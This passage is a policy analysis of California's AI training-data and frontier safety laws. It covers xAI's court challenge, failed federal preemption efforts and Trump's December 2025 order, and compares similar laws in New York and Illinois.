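### xAI's lawsuit

AB 2013 requires training-data summaries that cover 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a brief summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

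In his ruling of 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue, because the company clearly did not want to disclose more and the state would not rule out enforcing its AI training data law against it. xAI won no other point, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

xAI's first claim was that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own only in general terms. It had not said that its data or its methods of cleaning them were unusual. A company that wants to win on this ground may therefore have to tell the court more about the data it is trying to keep secret.

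The free-speech claim was stronger. Under a recent Ninth Circuit decision, a law that makes a company disclose information directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the disclosure is commercial speech. Bernal decided that these summaries probably were commercial speech. xAI argued that the state's real aim was to influence what xAI's models say by exposing bias in their training data. Bernal found nothing in the law to support that, and noted that the wording xAI quoted came from a labor federation that had supported the bill.

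Bernal therefore applied the milder *Central Hudson* test. xAI doubted that the summaries would be useful to consumers, but Bernal wrote that this "strains credulity", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Still, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced evidence. He also rejected, for now, its argument that terms such as "dataset" were too vague, noting that the company used the word easily in its own complaint.

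If the Ninth Circuit ruled for xAI because it found that such summaries were not commercial speech, the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to publish would also be at risk. SB 53's incident reports would be safer, because they go to a state agency rather than the public.

A lawsuit of this kind puts limited pressure on California because the law remains in force while the case continues, and OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with it. The two companies also have more to lose from suing because they are negotiating with the state over other laws.

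### Reasons to keep the companies and to regulate them

Becerra's first budget will depend on the success of companies whose products he wants the power to switch off. But his interest in their tax revenue can also favor stricter rules, because a serious AI accident could frighten investors and cause the crash that the Legislative Analyst's Office fears. A rule that prevented such an accident would protect the budget as well as the public. However, a rule that slows a developer can reduce share prices at once, while the governor gets no credit for preventing a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

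The industry's gains also go to relatively few people. Jobs in the Bay Area's information industry fell by 1.3% from September 2024 to August 2025, according to the Bay Area Council Economic Institute, a business-backed think tank. Its director, Jeff Bellisario, said AI was "not a job-gainer" on balance. Most voters do not own Anthropic shares, but many depend on schools and health care funded partly by taxes on those shares.

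## Can Washington override California, and do other states follow it?

Congress could override California's AI laws by passing a statute, but it has tried and failed. President Donald Trump cannot override them by executive order. He has instead told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from some of those states. As of early December 2026, California is not known to have lost a law or a grant as a result. New York and Illinois have passed laws that resemble SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, and Illinois now requires more of developers than California does.

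### What a president can and cannot do

The US Constitution makes federal law superior to state law, so a valid federal statute preempts, or displaces, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt a whole subject in advance. When it deregulated the airlines, it barred states from regulating fares, routes and services. Under the Clean Air Act, a state cannot set its own emission limits for new cars unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the powers that Congress has given them.

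An executive order is an instruction to the president's own branch of government. He can use one to tell agencies what to study, whom to sue and how to award grants if Congress has left them a choice. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that Congress itself displaced state rules on airlines and cars, while Trump is trying to do the same for AI through lawsuits. Companies must still obey a state law until a judge rules against it.

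### Two failures in Congress

Republicans tried to stop state AI laws twice in 2025. The first attempt was a ten-year ban in that summer's budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Republicans tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warned that the revised wording put all $42.45 billion of the program at risk for states that refused to comply.

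Opposition to the ban came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, wrote to congressional leaders against it, and so did 17 Republican governors. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans then tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but dropped it in December after influential members of their own party objected, as Moore and Shaw reported.

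OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lobbied for federal rules that would override the states. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban as too blunt, though he wanted a federal transparency standard.

### Trump's order of December 2025

On 11 December, days after the second failure, Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and assigned tasks to federal agencies.

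| Task | Deadline | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department creates a task force to sue states | 30 days | Created on 9 January; no reported suit against a California AI law |
| Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Unclear whether it published the list |
| Commerce bars listed states from part of the BEAD money | 11 March 2026 | No reported loss for California |
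| Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | No reported standard |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says when it thinks federal law preempts state rules on AI output | 11 March 2026 | Draft statement in July |
| White House advisers draft a preemption bill | None | Outline in March; no law |

The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", but The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) predicted that California would be hardest hit because it had passed the most AI rules. The order tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information, which could include California's SB 53 and its training-data law, AB 2013.

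California's rules on children and chatbots look safer. The order bars the White House's bill from preempting child safety laws. That exception does not limit the task force's lawsuits, but the White House has said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers.

Newsom called the order corrupt and continued to sign AI laws. More than 30 California organizations had already asked him, Bonta and legislative leaders to publicly oppose federal preemption.

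### What the task force has done

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the Justice Department's task force in a 2026 memo to employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The Justice Department's only known court challenge to a state AI law was against Colorado's. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued over that law, which Trump's order had criticized. The department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reported that the law's ban on discrimination exempted AI systems that companies used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.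 Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department did not immediately say whether the case was part of the task force's work.

No court decided who was right, because Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with a milder one based on giving people notice. A lawsuit can therefore help change a state's law without a ruling, at least if the state already has doubts about the law.

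That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not address discrimination. The FTC's theory also fits the law poorly, because the commission's draft statement concerns state laws that would make a company alter its AI system's output, while SB 53 regulates safety plans and incident reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, says the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). To challenge SB 53, the task force would probably have to rely on free speech or on the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state laws that burden national trade, which the Supreme Court weakened in 2023.

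The most serious court challenge to a California AI law comes from a company, xAI, rather than the federal government. Its appeal over AB 2013 is before the Ninth Circuit. Bonta told the judges in July that the law regulates "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undo similar laws elsewhere. That outcome would do more for Trump's policy than anything the task force is known to have done.

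### The broadband money

The order threatens BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states have paid to build networks. *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*, a post on the consultant's blog POTs and PANs, put the national total at more than $20 billion. California's entire BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, so even a complete loss would be small relative to the state's budget.

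A second clause could matter more. It requires every federal agency to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it has the money. If agencies attached this condition to research or transportation grants, a governor would have to take the threat of losing them seriously.

California would sue, as it has before. The California Department of Justice's *SB X1 1 Report 2026* (2026) estimates that its lawsuits against the Trump administration have protected $207.1 billion in federal funding for the state. The department is assessing its own work, but the cases show what California would argue. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency needs authority from Congress to add a condition to a grant.

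### Federal power without a new law

Washington has some strong powers over AI companies under older statutes. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. It lifted the controls by the end of the month after members of Congress from both parties questioned their legal basis, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). California has no comparable power, though Newsom's advisers have proposed one.

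Trump has otherwise relied on voluntary cooperation. In June he signed an order inviting developers to give the government their models for review up to 30 days before release. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no one can enforce it in court.

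The accord calls for outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. But a company that dropped its auditor would break no federal rule, while a large developer that fails to follow its published SB 53 framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

State law could still give the accord some force. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its safety controls, Bonta could sue it under the Unfair Competition Law. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these commitments match what they tell state attorneys general.

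### What the new Congress changes

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. After the new Congress meets in January, Republicans will need Democratic votes to preempt California's laws, and Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena AI companies and federal officials.

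Democrats still cannot pass a strong AI law over Trump's objection. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all vote, and Democrats are up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even to get a bill to Trump's desk. Trump has said he is open to more guardrails, but he has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

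The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It replaced their June draft, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

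Judges might have read the word "new" as exempting SB 53. But the bill would have blocked much of what Newsom's advisers recommended in November, including mandatory testing and faster incident reports. It would not have stopped Bonta's suit against OpenAI, because it preserves general laws such as the bans on unfair competition and public nuisance.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Under her November outline, federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. Obernolte has not agreed to the change. Companies might still face different rules in each state, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises from the industry's side. Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means, for example if California required faster incident reports and the federal law required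 more detailed ones.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that none of the speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If they are right, California's laws will stay in force by default.

### New York and Illinois

California can set rules for the country in two ways. Companies may follow its law everywhere, or other states may copy it.

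New York's RAISE Act was tougher when it passed in June 2025. It covered developers that spent more than $100 million and would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar ban. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, cut the ban and brought the act into line with SB 53. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

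Like SB 53, the RAISE Act uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. It is stricter about safety incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, and about penalties, which rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. It does not require independent audits.

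Illinois's SB 315, which passed in 2026, does require independent audits. It uses the same computing threshold, and an auditor must check each year whether a large developer is following its own safety policies. The auditor does not judge whether those policies are good enough, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The bill won nearly unanimous support from both parties, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

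California and Illinois now influence each other. Illinois built on California's law, and five months after the Illinois House passed its bill, Newsom's administration recommended that California require independent testing.

Republican states have found it harder to follow California's lead. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day reporting deadline as SB 53. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia later won a state Senate seat and plans to try again.

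A letter could not have stopped a Democratic legislature so easily. The nationwide effect of federal pressure is hard to measure. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by 1 July, down from 39 a year earlier. The number of laws fell less sharply, from 121 to 109, and he found no simple link to party or to the broadband money a state stood to lose.

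### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI changed its approach as preemption stalled in Congress. In a May 2026 interview with Politico, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, described a strategy of "reverse federalism". The company would encourage several large states to pass similar laws instead of waiting for Congress to set a standard. Together, those laws would work as a national standard that Congress could later adopt.

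OpenAI's shared framework for California, New York and Illinois, released that month, fits the strategy, as does its support for the Illinois bill.

A company has good reasons to want this. It can write one set of documents and train one compliance team. It can also influence the wording of bills by supporting them early, as OpenAI did with California's 2026 law on children and chatbots. If the states settle on disclosure and audits, lawmakers may feel less pressure to ban dangerous models or limit automated research. OpenAI can also afford auditors more easily than a smaller rival, though the revenue threshold exempts most startups.

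The strategy depends on states keeping their laws similar, which they have no duty to do. Illinois added audits to California's model within a year, and California may now add licensed auditors and shutdown orders. Any state that wants to appear tougher than the last can raise the standard for the whole country, using a system OpenAI would have helped create.

### Other states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. OpenAI does not need to be headquartered in these states for them to sue, because the alleged harm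 happened to their own residents.

Brenna Bird, the Iowa attorney general who joined the cease-and-desist demand to OpenAI, is a Republican. Her participation makes it harder to dismiss Bonta's suit as a Democratic campaign, though a demand letter requires much less of a state than a lawsuit does.

Bonta's case depends more on location than the other eight do, because it concerns OpenAI's testing before release rather than a product that people in every state use. Iowa could sue over an attack that damaged computers in Iowa, but it would have a weaker claim to supervise a laboratory in another state.

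Moving to a Republican state would protect a company less than it once did. In November, Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas and Ohio. A company that moved its headquarters to Austin in 2027 to get away from Bonta would still face a Democratic attorney general.

### One national standard or many?

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued for a national standard at the December panel. States define AI products differently, he said, and some of their internet laws conflict. Some require a service to check users' ages, while others limit the personal information it can collect to do so. Small companies find this hardest to manage and may leave some states.

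CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about growth.

State AI laws also face an objection about democratic representation. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, complained in a letter that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global. The same complaint applies to California, since a Texan who uses ChatGPT cannot vote for the legislators in Sacramento who regulate how OpenAI tests it.

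Fiefia answered that states acted because Congress had not, and that federal lawmakers can learn from the different rules states try. He objected even to a three-year pause, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is strongest for consumer products, where hundreds of bills affect companies of every size. It is weak for frontier safety laws, because only a few developers have to follow them and one framework can cover several states, as OpenAI's does.

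Still, a federal law makes the most sense for frontier safety. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stop at a state line, and federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot, as Lehane argued in 2025. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. These are reasons to pass a strong federal law, but the 2025 ban would have blocked the states' rules for ten years without putting any federal safety rules in their place.
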